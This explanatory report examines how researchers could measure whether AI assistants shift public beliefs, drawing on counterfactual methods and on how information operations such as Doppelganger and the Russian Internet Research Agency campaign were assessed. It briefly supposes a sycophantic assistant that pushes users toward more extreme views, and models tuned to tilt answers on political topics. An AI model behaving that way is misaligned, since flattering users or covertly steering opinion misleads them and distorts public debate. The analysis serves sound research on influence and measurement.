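# Measuring Whether AI Assistants Shift Public Beliefs

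## What it means for an AI assistant to shift public belief

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The term covers general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and the AI-written answers that search engines and social media services show their users. People ask assistants about recipes and spreadsheets, and also about vaccines, crime, immigration and candidates for office. An answer may slightly change a reader's views. Across hundreds of millions of people, such changes could add up to a shift in public belief. They could also cancel out, or people might have come to the same views by reading a newspaper.

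Experiments can show that a single conversation changes opinions. The heise online article *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* reports that, in studies run before elections in the United States, Britain and Poland, a short exchange with a chatbot could move political preferences more than election advertising does, in some cases by 10 percentage points. A change in a whole population is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without assistants. Armies, governments and advertisers have had the same difficulty for decades in measuring the effects of leaflets, broadcasts and social media campaigns.

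### How many people use AI assistants

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October that its Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) gives this as a monthly count.

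Adding these totals would overstate the audience because many people presumably use both products. A monthly count also includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses. One person can even be counted several times in the same total. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged in its own study that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can produce duplicates.

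Surveys give firmer figures, though each covers one country. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Of these, 49% said they use chatbots, and 24% said they do so at least once a day. Although 42% of all adults use chatbots to search for information, only 13% use them to get news. AI summaries at the top of search results reach more people. Six in ten adults said they read them, and another 10% were not sure whether they do. This uncertainty makes it harder to study exposure, meaning how much of an assistant's output a person received, because some people evidently cannot report it.

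Chatbot use also varies by age. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), and that roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. If chatbots do change their users' opinions, the change will reach younger adults first and could open a gap between generations that the national average would hide.

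The best-known figure for politics comes from Britain. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or political issues, a category that explicitly included the election. That is 13% of eligible voters. The question covered the previous four weeks, although the paper's abstract says one week. When the same survey asked people to select the sources from which they had found out about politics, 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media. The estimate of how many voters consulted a chatbot therefore depends on how the question is worded. Both figures are more than two years old, and chatbot use has grown considerably since.

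### Belief, attitude, certainty and behaviour

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether violent crime has risen in the past year, and learns that it has fallen. The answer might change at least four things about that person. A belief is what someone takes to be true, in this case about the crime rate. An attitude is what someone favours or opposes, and the person may or may not now be less supportive of longer prison sentences. Certainty is how sure someone is of a belief or an attitude. Behaviour is what the person does next, such as voting for a different candidate or buying a burglar alarm.

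These four need not change together. A voter can accept that crime has fallen and still want longer sentences, perhaps because they think long sentences caused the drop. Another may come to prefer a new party but not vote on polling day. A study that measures one of the four therefore gives at best indirect evidence about the other three, and reports of AI "changing minds" often don't specify which one the researchers measured.

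Knowledge and certainty can move in opposite directions. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot called BallotBot, which drew on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums. They gave a random selection of voters either the chatbot or an ordinary digital version of the guide. The voters with the chatbot became better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures and less overconfident about what they knew. A survey that measured only certainty might have recorded this as a loss, while one that measured only factual knowledge would have missed the change in confidence.

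### An effect is a difference from a counterfactual

An assistant's effect on public belief is the difference between what people believe and what they would have believed without it. This can differ from the change in belief after the assistant appears. Suppose support for a carbon tax in some country rises from 50 to 56 points on a 100-point scale in the year after a popular assistant appears. If an energy crisis that year would have raised support to 55 anyway, the assistant's effect is one point, not six. If support would have risen to 60 without the assistant, its effect is minus four, even though support went up.

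What would have happened without the cause under study is the counterfactual. An effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, and the state of opinion beforehand enters into it only as a clue to what the counterfactual might have been. Statisticians write the average effect like this:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y is the outcome the researcher measures, such as a person's support for the tax on the 100-point scale. Y(1) is a person's outcome if the cause is present, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome at the same moment if the cause is absent. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect on that person. E stands for the expected value, which here means the average over everyone in the population of interest. ATE is the average treatment effect, where "treatment", a term borrowed from medicine, means any cause whose effect someone wants to know.

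Suppose a public consists of four people who would score 30, 40, 60 and 70 without assistants, but score 34, 40, 58 and 76 with them. The individual effects are +4, 0, −2 and +6, which sum to 8, so the average treatment effect is 2 points. The average does not show that one person's score stayed the same and another's fell.

Researchers can never observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. If someone has used an assistant, researchers can record only their Y(1). Experimenters therefore assign people to groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. They can then use the untreated group's mean to estimate what the treated group's mean would have been without the treatment.

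The researcher still has to specify three things in the formula. The first is when to measure, because an effect seen ten minutes after a conversation may have vanished by the following month. The second is the population, because the average effect among chatbot users will usually differ from the average among all US adults when half of those adults use no chatbot. The third is what "absent" means in Y(0), and much of the public argument about AI and opinion is mistaken on this point.

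### Three questions, each with its own comparison group

People who ask whether AI assistants change beliefs may mean any of three similar-sounding questions. The definition of Y(0), the belief a person would hold in the comparison condition, differs across the three.

| Question | Y(1): the outcome when a person... | Y(0): the outcome when the same person... |
|---|---|---|
| What does one conversation do? | discusses the topic with an assistant | has no such conversation, or has one about something unrelated |
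| What does using assistants rather than other sources do? | gets information from an assistant | gets it wherever they otherwise would have: a search engine, the news, a friend, or nowhere |
| What does one model's behaviour do compared with another's? | uses an assistant that behaves in one way | uses an assistant that behaves in another way |

The measured effect of an AI assistant depends on what it is compared with. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help, and tested what they learned about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people who had no help, but not substantively more than Google users. A journalist could honestly cite the first result as evidence that chatbots teach people about politics, or the second as evidence that they make no difference.

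A conversation with an AI assistant may change someone's mind a great deal, but if it replaced a web search that would have changed it just as much, the spread of assistants has had no effect on what that person believes. Measuring whether assistants have altered public opinion therefore requires comparing them with the sources people would otherwise have used. Most of the striking results about persuasion instead compare a conversation with no conversation.

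That comparison is less clear-cut outside the laboratory. Without assistants, some people would search the web, some would ask a relative, and some would never look into the matter, so the real Y(0) is a mixture in unknown proportions. The mixture is also changing. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with ordinary internet search, and note that most search engines now have AI features. With six in ten US adults reading AI summaries, a "search engine" group is becoming a second group of AI users.

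A researcher who compares one model's behaviour with another's takes the existence of assistants for granted. The comparison might be between two companies' models, the same model before and after an update, or the same model under two sets of instructions. The UK researchers did the last of these when they told one version of GPT-4o to be persuasive and left another at its default. A developer needs this comparison before releasing a model, as does a regulator who suspects a company of tilting its answers. Differences between models can matter even when the shift from search to assistants has no average effect. Suppose half the public uses a model that nudges people two points to the left and half uses one that nudges them two points to the right. The average effect over all users is zero, but the two models' effects differ by four points.

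A chatbot instructed to argue for a candidate is a different treatment from one that simply answers what it is asked. In ordinary use, people ask an assistant whatever they like, and nobody has told it to persuade them. A large effect from a persuasive chatbot shows what the technology can do in one conversation, but does not establish how ordinary use affects beliefs.

### How a public can change while its average stays put

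A population-level shift is a change in the distribution of beliefs or attitudes across a whole public, compared with what it would otherwise have been. The distribution is the full pattern of who holds which views, and the average is only one feature of it.

Suppose that assistants move half the public from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale of support for some policy, and the other half from 80 to 60. The mean is 50 both before and after, and the average treatment effect is zero because half the individual effects are +20 and half are −20. Yet everyone has moved by 20 points, and the gap between the two groups has shrunk from 60 points to 20. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, describes how far people typically are from the mean, and here it falls from 30 to 10.

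If assistants gave everybody the same middle-of-the-road answer, people's beliefs could converge while the mean stayed at 50. A sycophantic assistant, which tells users what they already think, might instead push the people at 20 down to 10 and the people at 80 up to 90. The mean would still be 50, but the public would be more polarized. A researcher who compared only averages would report no effect in either case.

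Polarisation is a narrower idea than spread, at least if it means that a public has divided into camps that are far apart. Suppose one public has half its members at 30 and half at 70, and another has three-quarters at 50, an eighth at 10 and an eighth at 90. Both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, but the first is two opposed blocs with nobody in between, while the second has a large centre and small fringes. A researcher has to look at the shape of the distribution to tell them apart.

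The choice of measure can determine which changes in belief a study detects. In their trials, Luettgau and colleagues recorded what they called a change in extremism when a person's answer crossed the middle of the scale. This captures people who switch sides, but it would miss someone who hardened from 80 to 95. It would also miss a shift in which everyone at 20 moved to 40 and everyone at 80 moved to 60, because nobody crosses 50.

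People can also become more or less certain of an opinion without changing it. If the same 60% of a country thinks a vaccine is safe, but most of them have gone from "probably" to "definitely", the headline poll figure stays the same. The added certainty may still matter when new evidence arrives and people have to decide whether to revise their view.

An assistant can also affect people who have never used one, because users talk to non-users. Researchers call this interference. The effect on the whole public includes these indirect effects, so it could be larger or smaller than the effect on users alone would suggest.

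### Why a shift is not in itself a harm

When an assistant leads people to drop a false belief, it shifts public belief in a way most people would call an improvement. Much of the worry about assistants and opinion nevertheless assumes that influence is harmful. Chatbots do make factual errors, and they give a single fluent answer where a search engine lists sources, which might leave people with a narrower view. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that chatbot users in the UK trials became better informed about political issues, to about the same extent as people who used search engines.

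In a Pew Research Center survey, 58% of US adults who use chatbots said that doing so helps how informed they are, and 10% said it hurts. This is weak evidence that they know more, since someone who has come to believe a confidently stated error will also feel better informed. It does show that many people turn to assistants wanting their beliefs to change, as they would when opening an encyclopaedia.

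A researcher can check whether a shift in factual beliefs moved toward the truth, but attitudes have no correct answer to check against. If a year of using assistants left a public more favourable to immigration, some people would welcome the change and others would deplore it, and no measurement could settle which of them was right. They might reasonably ask whether the assistants gave accurate and relevant reasons, whether they left out the case for the other side, and whether anyone had tuned them to produce the result. Convergence is also ambiguous, because people's beliefs may become more alike when more of them learn the facts or when they all pick up the same mistake from one widely used model. In either case, a researcher can measure the size of a shift without judging whether it is good.

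### How assistants differ from information operations

An information operation is an organised effort by a state, a military or another group to change what a target audience thinks or does. Examples include dropping leaflets that urge enemy soldiers to surrender and running a network of fake social media accounts before an election. Measuring the effects of these operations is the nearest precedent for measuring whether AI assistants shift public beliefs, and in some respects it is easier.

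The people running an information operation, such as a leaflet campaign, normally know its purpose, so an evaluator knows which audience to study, which belief or action to measure, and which direction would count as success. Ordinary use of an assistant often has no intended direction. Any influence may come from unplanned habits of wording or emphasis, on topics that nobody thought to check. An evaluator therefore has to look for movement in either direction on many subjects, and the more subjects they search, the more likely they are to find an apparent effect that is due to chance. However, a company or government can instruct a model to favour one side, and an assistant given such an instruction becomes a means of running an information operation.

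The audience is also different. Leaflets reach people who did not ask for them, whether hostile or sympathetic, while an assistant's users start the exchange themselves and people who distrust it can stay away. Among US adults who do not use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. Users and non-users therefore differ before any conversation begins. Who starts the exchange may also be changing in some cases. In December 2026 OpenAI extended its "dots", assistants that take on continuing tasks, to a much larger group of subscribers, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that they find ways to help before the user asks. An assistant that starts the exchange is more like a broadcaster than one that waits for a question, though OpenAI's examples, a rising internet bill and a cheaper television, are far from politics.

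Unlike a leaflet, which has one text that anybody can read, an assistant gives private answers that depend on how the user phrased the question and sometimes on what the assistant has stored about that user. OpenAI's dots, for example, learn their owner's preferences and remember past conversations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Two neighbours can ask the same question and get different replies, so a researcher who wants to know what "the assistant" told the public has no single text to examine.

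Activity is far easier to count than influence, both for assistants and for information operations. Evaluators of these operations call the number of leaflets dropped a measure of performance, and evidence that the audience changed in the intended way a measure of effectiveness. The billion-user totals that OpenAI and Alphabet publish are measures of performance in this sense.

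## How information operations have judged their own success

A message usually passes through several stages before it changes what people do. Someone produces and distributes it (output), it appears in front of people (reach), and some of them click on it, share it or reply (engagement). A few may then revise a belief or an attitude, and fewer still may behave differently as a result. The later stages are mostly harder to measure. An army knows how many leaflets it printed, and a social media company counts views and clicks automatically, but neither has an automatic record of whether readers changed their minds.

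Engagement is a poor guide to belief. People can come to believe something without clicking on it, and they can share a post because they find it ridiculous.

The military distinguishes measures of performance, which cover output and sometimes reach, from measures of effectiveness, which concern belief and behaviour. In US Army doctrine, a measure of effectiveness is tied to an objective and specifies what the target audience would need to do to show that the effect had occurred. In *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments*, an essay about failing at assessing information operations, Major Kara Masick quotes the definition and notes that assessors often use looser "indicators of effectiveness" instead, such as the number of people following an account.

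In a leaflet campaign urging enemy soldiers to surrender, the number of soldiers who keep a leaflet is an indicator, and the number who surrender is a measure of effectiveness. The campaign's effect is the number of surrenders it caused, so a commander can meet a target for effectiveness with a campaign that had no effect. If 500 soldiers surrender, but 450 would have done so anyway because they had run out of food, the effect is 50 surrenders.

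Much of the software that analysts use to follow influence campaigns covers only the early stages. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) examines the limits of these tools and separates describing how information flows from measuring what it does to people. Inconsistent vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several methods for judging a campaign's impact and notes that they use different terms for it, including "effect", "degree" and "effectiveness". Two analysts who both report a campaign's impact may be describing different stages.

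### What the US military knew about its results

In 2015 the US Defense Department was spending more than $250 million a year on efforts to inform, influence and persuade. Paul, Yeats and colleagues (2015), at the non-profit RAND Corporation, wrote *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade* to help the department learn what this spending achieved. They drew on more than 100 interviews with specialists in defence, marketing and academic evaluation. They found that the department had persistently underfunded assessment, and that producing any assessments had been difficult across the government.

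Some of the failures were basic. Evaluators need a baseline, a measurement of the audience before the campaign starts, but Paul and colleagues observe that people who agree with this principle often ignore it. Evaluators also need to ask the same questions in the same way for years, because attitudes can change slowly. But military units rotate, and a new commander may bring new priorities. If the survey changes along with the staff, the new wording may produce an apparent shift in opinion.

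Paul and colleagues also recommend writing down a theory of change, a statement of how each activity is supposed to lead to the result. This helps evaluators work out why a campaign fell short. If a radio station urges villagers to report roadside bombs and no reports arrive, the transmitter may have been too weak, or the villagers may have heard the message but been too frightened to act. More broadcasts might solve the first problem but not the second. An evaluator who has recorded only the hours of airtime cannot tell which problem occurred.

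A commander who wants villagers to stay off a road may not care why they stay off it, but a legislator deciding whether to pay for another year of broadcasts needs to know whether the broadcasts caused the change. Paul and colleagues note that a programme is more likely to keep its funding if its staff can claim that it caused a result. The people with the best access to the evidence therefore have the most to lose from a bad result. Paul and colleagues also describe a military tendency to be overoptimistic about an effort's prospects and reluctant to abandon it.

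Masick describes the same problem from experience, in an essay of twelve confessions modelled on the steps of a recovery programme for alcoholics. In one, Masick admits to having tried to make operations look perfect to prove their worth beside weapons with immediate results. In another, Masick admits to having both run and evaluated the same operations. Masick proposes a separate unit of experienced operators who would assess only other people's campaigns. Masick sees these assessors' continuing stake in the military's success as an advantage, but it would also limit their independence.

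Paul and colleagues at RAND maintain that attributing a change to a campaign is hard but "never impossible". Masick, however, thinks that complete attribution will never happen for most operations, because there is no identical audience that did not receive the message. Masick imagines a public health body that is halfway through a campaign to promote handwashing when COVID-19 arrives. Handwashing soars, and no one can tell how much of the increase the campaign caused.

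The two positions are closer than they sound. Paul and colleagues are thinking of evaluators who plan the assessment before the campaign begins, when they can still leave some towns out and compare them with the rest. Masick accepts that randomised field experiments are the best practice, but suspects that policy would restrict them for military operations. When there is no comparison group, Masick suggests listing the possible causes of a change and asking which is the most likely. Operators can also plant a tracer, such as an unusual phrase or image, and watch where it turns up. A tracer is good evidence of how far a message has travelled but weaker evidence of belief, since people also repeat phrases to mock or rebut them.

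### Readers who leave no trace

The US State Department once ran a Digital Outreach Team, whose members joined Arabic-language discussions online and argued for American policy while trying to come across as real individuals. Khatib, Dutton and Thelwall evaluated the team in a 2011 paper that Masick quotes. They could study only the people who replied, because those who read the exchange silently left no evidence of whether the arguments had convinced them. The evaluators had reason to think this mattered, since the "spiral of silence" theory holds that people are less likely to speak up when they believe their view is in the minority. A reader whom the team had won over might therefore have been especially unlikely to say so.

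Low engagement is hard to interpret, and this was at issue in a 2022 dispute. The company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed a covert pro-Western campaign that Twitter and Meta had removed, and concluded that the data showed the limits of using fake accounts to build influence. Masick objects that they relied mainly on follower counts and other engagement figures, from an incomplete and probably non-random sample of the campaign. Masick is right on this narrow point, because a post with no replies may have persuaded nobody or hundreds of silent readers.

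The objection no longer applies when reach is also close to zero, because a post cannot directly persuade people who never saw it. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, told Canadian parliamentarians that a Russian operation called Secondary Infektion posted hundreds of items on hundreds of platforms between 2014 and 2019, and that no real person appears to have seen any of them, according to the record on openparliament.ca. A reliable count of viewers, unlike a count of likes and replies, therefore sets an upper limit on how many people a message can have persuaded directly.

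### Reporting activity and publicity as success

In August 2024 an anonymous source gave journalists about 3,000 internal files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor for the Kremlin with just over 100 staff. In its best-known campaign, Doppelganger, the agency copied the websites of newspapers such as the *Washington Post* and Germany's *Bild*. It planted one story on each copy, among links to the real site, and used social media comments to draw readers to the copies. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and discussed them in the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

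Rid found that the agency treated being caught as an achievement. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about its work. In some documents, the agency boasted of this coverage before giving any figures for what it had done. A promotional video for Russia's presidential administration opened by saying that the West had exposed the campaign and given it a name. Rid's explanation is that the agency's most important audience was the client who paid for the work, and that alarmed newspaper articles impressed this client more than modest click counts would have.

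Rid goes further and argues that Western fear made the agency effective. He is right if the outcome is press attention, since most of those articles would not exist without the campaign. But an article warning Germans about a forged website doesn't show that any German changed their mind about Ukraine. At Lund University, Pamment and Tsurtsumia examined more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and concluded in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) that the campaign's impact had been overestimated. Some of the overestimates came from Western analysts. Pamment and Tsurtsumia also found that the agency had exploited Western countermeasures to strengthen its position.

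The agency's output figures need checking too. The newsletter writer pdjukes, in *'Engineering Human Souls'*, gives a total of 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day and some 2,800 a day for every member of staff. Yet Rid judged from the time lags and mistakes in the comment logs that people had posted by hand. Both can be true only if the total includes automated or outsourced posts missing from the logs Rid examined. The agency may instead have inflated its numbers. Rid found its record-keeping too careless for its claims about its own effects to count as proof of them. The files are better evidence of how this kind of work is organised, and CREST's *The Deceptors* uses them for that purpose.

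Outsiders have produced a firmer figure for one part of the campaign. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined 480 leaked screenshots of the agency's Facebook advertising accounts with more than 8,000 advertisements that investigators had already detected. It estimates that the advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks in the European Union after the EU imposed sanctions on the agency in July 2023. Even if each click came from a different person, that is fewer than three in every 10,000 EU residents. Many more people saw the advertisements without clicking, and their reactions are unknown.

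The agency did set some goals for changing public opinion. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, notes that the leaked documents expressed the objectives for Germany as approval ratings, and according to pdjukes one document defined success as the far-right party AfD polling at 20%. This is a specific measure of effectiveness, but the agency was trying to inflame existing German complaints about heating bills and immigration, either of which could have raised the party's support unaided. The agency had no estimate of how the party would have polled without the campaign, so the target could have been met even if the agency had done nothing.

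Chinese operators have kept similar records of their own work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes status reports that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement polished with ChatGPT before OpenAI banned the account. The reports covered what they called "cyber special operations". One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. In a separate operation about the arrest of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina, the instructions required staff to send daily progress updates and each fake account to post 20 times a day, a quota that could be met even if nobody read the posts.

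The Chinese reports did claim some results beyond the operation's own activity. Dissidents had supposedly lost followers, posted less or given up, and X had restricted the account of one critic, Hui Bo. OpenAI confirmed that the restriction existed, but not that the operation had caused it. Harassment is easier to assess than persuasion, because an operator can look at a target's account to see whether that person has stopped posting. The same unit also tried to turn the Japanese public against Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, an effect it could not check by looking at one account. The videos OpenAI found from that effort had at most four views each.

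People who expose disinformation campaigns also have reasons to exaggerate their effects. Journalists want a striking story and researchers want grants. Rid remarks, half in jest, that people can make money in Washington and Brussels as well as in Moscow by overstating the effects of disinformation, and that Washington may pay best. Operators and the people who expose them may therefore agree that a campaign was powerful when neither group has measured its effect on anyone's beliefs.

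### The Breakout Scale

Unlike its operators, investigators who discover an operation from outside often do not know what it was meant to achieve, and they cannot survey its audience while it is still running. *The Breakout Scale*, published by Ben Nimmo in 2020, proposes comparing operations by how far their content has spread from where it started, using only what anyone can observe online. The scale has six categories, and OpenAI now uses it to rate operations that misuse ChatGPT.

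| Category | What has happened | Operations that OpenAI has placed here |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | Chinese-origin posts about US data centres and tariffs |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Posts linked to the Russian Rybar network (top end); a fake research institute (low end) |
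| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Articles about the alleged cult leader in Argentina; articles criticising the West in African news outlets (both low end) |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | |

Nimmo presents the result as a comparison of probable impact. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* describes the purpose more bluntly, as letting analysts measure impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. This makes the scale practical, but it also means that a high rating is not evidence that anyone was persuaded. Most of the categories describe reach and the kind of person or outlet that provided it.

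Recent ratings show that a higher category does not always mean a larger audience. The Argentine operation's Facebook pages had a few hundred followers each, and typical posts received fewer than ten reactions, but it reached Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles. The Rybar network stopped at Category Three, although its main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers and one English-language post that its operators generated with ChatGPT had over 150,000 views. Nimmo's ordering makes sense as a warning, since a newspaper can carry a story to people who would never follow a propaganda channel, but it does not rank operations by how many minds they changed.

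The top category mixes different things. An operation can reach it by including a call for violence, even if nobody heeds it. Taken literally, a "policy response" would also cover the EU's sanctions on the Social Design Agency. The EU imposed those in response to catching the agency, so they don't show that Europeans had believed it.

Assigning a category takes some judgement at the bottom of the scale too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, one blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and the other attacking US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI put the activity in Category One because it spanned a single platform, but the same report describes the first group's content as appearing on several platforms, which would seem to make it a Two. The difference hardly matters, because most of the posts drew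 little or no engagement. The operators' own work reports dealt with keeping accounts active, making content attractive and avoiding detection. OpenAI saw no sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion, but it relied on the lack of visible spread and did not survey the public. It also had an interest in the case, as some of the related accounts were spreading false claims about ChatGPT's security.

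A fake research institute is harder to rate on the scale. Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", which lists real experts who never agreed to join and publishes an index that rates Russia highly. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt considers its modest reach less notable than the infrastructure behind it. The operators also tried to place fabricated papers on genuine academic hosting sites. Such a paper succeeds if one policy adviser cites it, even if it never goes viral.

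*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues more generally that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek virality but fails where wide exposure is unnecessary. The paper cites a 2025 case in which Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, disrupted an operation that used fake personas to promote political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic judged that operations built on relationships and on joining communities needed other measures alongside the scale. The paper proposes accounting for community integration, individual conversations between people and AI, and the information contained in the models.

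The criticism is sound. A persona that spends a year earning the trust of forty people in a private group would stay in Category One even if it changed all their votes. But counting friendships or group memberships does not solve the Digital Outreach Team's problem, because a community may like an operator without changing its beliefs.

### What studies with comparison groups found

Neither operators' reports nor breakout ratings include a comparison group of people who did not receive the message. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarises a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that considered only research with such a group. The reviewers, based at Princeton University, found 82 studies published between 1995 and 2020 that examined a specific population an influence operation had targeted, compared measurable beliefs or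 behaviour between people who were exposed and people who were not, and met minimum standards of statistical credibility.

The strongest findings concerned either four to thirty years of exposure to newspapers, radio or television, or a few days of exposure to social media. Several of the long-term studies, including studies of foreign-backed television in Ukraine and Taiwan, found that exposure won votes for a particular party, and others found that it increased political violence. Some of the social media operations shifted political beliefs, increased xenophobia or made people more doubtful about vaccines.

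So influence operations can affect people, and researchers can detect the effect when they have a comparison group. The review is less informative about how often this happens. Researchers tend to study large or notorious campaigns, and journals are more likely to publish clear effects than null results, so the 82 studies are not a representative sample of all the operations that governments and parties have tried. The category is also broad enough to include posts by the AfD, which campaigns openly under its own name.

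The evidence was thinnest on the topics that most worried policymakers. Only 21 of the 82 studies looked at social media, and 14 of those covered only Facebook or Twitter. No study directly compared different tactics. Only one study examined a foreign government's use of social media to sway voters in a democracy. It looked at the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election and found no effect on the beliefs of American Twitter users.

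No study measured effects over weeks or months. The short studies often lacked a later follow-up to check whether a change had lasted. Bateman and colleagues point out that governments and platforms mostly act on this longer timescale, in the weeks and months around an election.

### Which lessons carry over to AI assistants

RAND's advice about baselines applies directly to AI assistants, but it is too late to collect a new baseline from before they arrived. Half of US adults already use chatbots and more read AI summaries, so the only record of what the public believed beforehand is in surveys run for other reasons. Companies keep releasing new models and features, though, so researchers can still measure people's views before each release and keep asking the same questions afterwards.

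Masick's warning about operators who evaluate their own work also applies to AI companies, but their bias may run the other way. The Social Design Agency had a reason to exaggerate its influence because it had to convince its client that it was changing minds. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has a reason to play down its political influence because it would rather not be known for swaying an election, although it may be happy to report that users feel better informed. Outside evaluators are useful in both cases.

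Almost everyone who uses an assistant reads its answers without saying whether they were persuaded. A person asks whether a vaccine is safe, reads the answer and closes the window, leaving no record of their reaction. An AI company can still track exposure much better than the Digital Outreach Team could, because it can know exactly which words it showed to which account. Anyone it allows to see the data can do the same, but the data doesn't show what the reader believed afterwards.

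The Breakout Scale does not transfer to AI assistants, because an assistant can give similar answers to millions of people separately, without any answer needing to spread. If a model's answers on immigration leaned slightly to one side in a hundred million private conversations, an investigator looking for content that spread between communities might find nothing.

AI-assisted operations mostly failed at distribution, so their low ratings do not imply that assistants have little influence. In the Rybar case, a single prompt to ChatGPT produced seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the difference was probably due to the accounts rather than the use of AI to write the text.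 Assistants do not have this distribution problem because people come to them with questions.

The effects reported in the Carnegie review are also a poor guide to the size of any effect from assistants. Someone who uses an assistant every day for six months falls into the period that no study covered, and extending an estimate from a few days to that period requires an assumption about fading. Suppose that each week of use moves a person's attitude by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. After the first week, the change is 0.1 points whether or not it later fades. If nothing fades, the total after a year is 5.2 points. If half of the accumulated change wears off each week before the next 0.1 arrives, the total never exceeds 0.2 points.

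## What a finding of no effect can rule out

The Carnegie reviewers found only one study of a foreign government's attempt to sway a democracy's voters through social media. It examined a Russian campaign and detected no effect. Researchers have since studied the same campaign with better data and also detected none. Such a result can mean that the campaign had almost no effect, or that the study was too small to detect the effect it had. To tell which, a reader needs to know how large an effect the study could have missed.

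The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, ran the campaign. Its staff posed as Americans on Twitter, Facebook and other platforms. US investigators concluded that the campaign was meant to help Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election and deepen political divisions. Twitter later identified the accounts and released their posts, so researchers could work out who might have seen them.

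### Who received the Russian posts

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a survey that happened to be running during the election. The polling firm YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves, the first in April 2016 and the last in late October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The respondents had agreed to share their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect eight months of posts from the accounts each respondent followed, about 1.2 billion in total, and search for those that came from the Russian accounts.

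The study measures potential exposure, meaning posts that could have appeared in a person's feed. In *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023), Joshua Tucker, who co-wrote the study, says that someone who follows ten accounts and logs in daily will see everything they post, while someone who follows 10,000 and logs in once a month will see a small fraction. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what people saw in their feeds.

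The ceiling is lower than the number of people exposed suggests, because a few people received most of the Russian posts. About 63% of respondents had at least one in their feeds, which would correspond to 32 million Americans. But 1% of respondents, or about 15 people, received 70% of the posts, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent had no Russian posts. If the posts were as unevenly spread in that month as over the whole campaign, the 15 most exposed people had about 280 each per day, and the least exposed 90% had about one every eleven days.

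Most people received almost none of the posts, and those who received a lot mostly favoured Trump already. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Even before any statistical test, there is good reason to doubt that the posts changed many votes.

### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, on scales from 0 to 100, and also placed themselves on an ideological scale. Eady and colleagues tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their answers more between April and October. In simplified form, their regression is:

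Y(October) − Y(April) = a + bX + e

Y is a person's position, scored so that a higher number is closer to Trump's. X is that person's exposure, a is the average change among people with no exposure, b is the extra change that goes with exposure, and e is whatever else moved the person. The researchers measured X both as a yes or no and as the logarithm of one plus the number of posts, which makes going from 10 posts to 100 count about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

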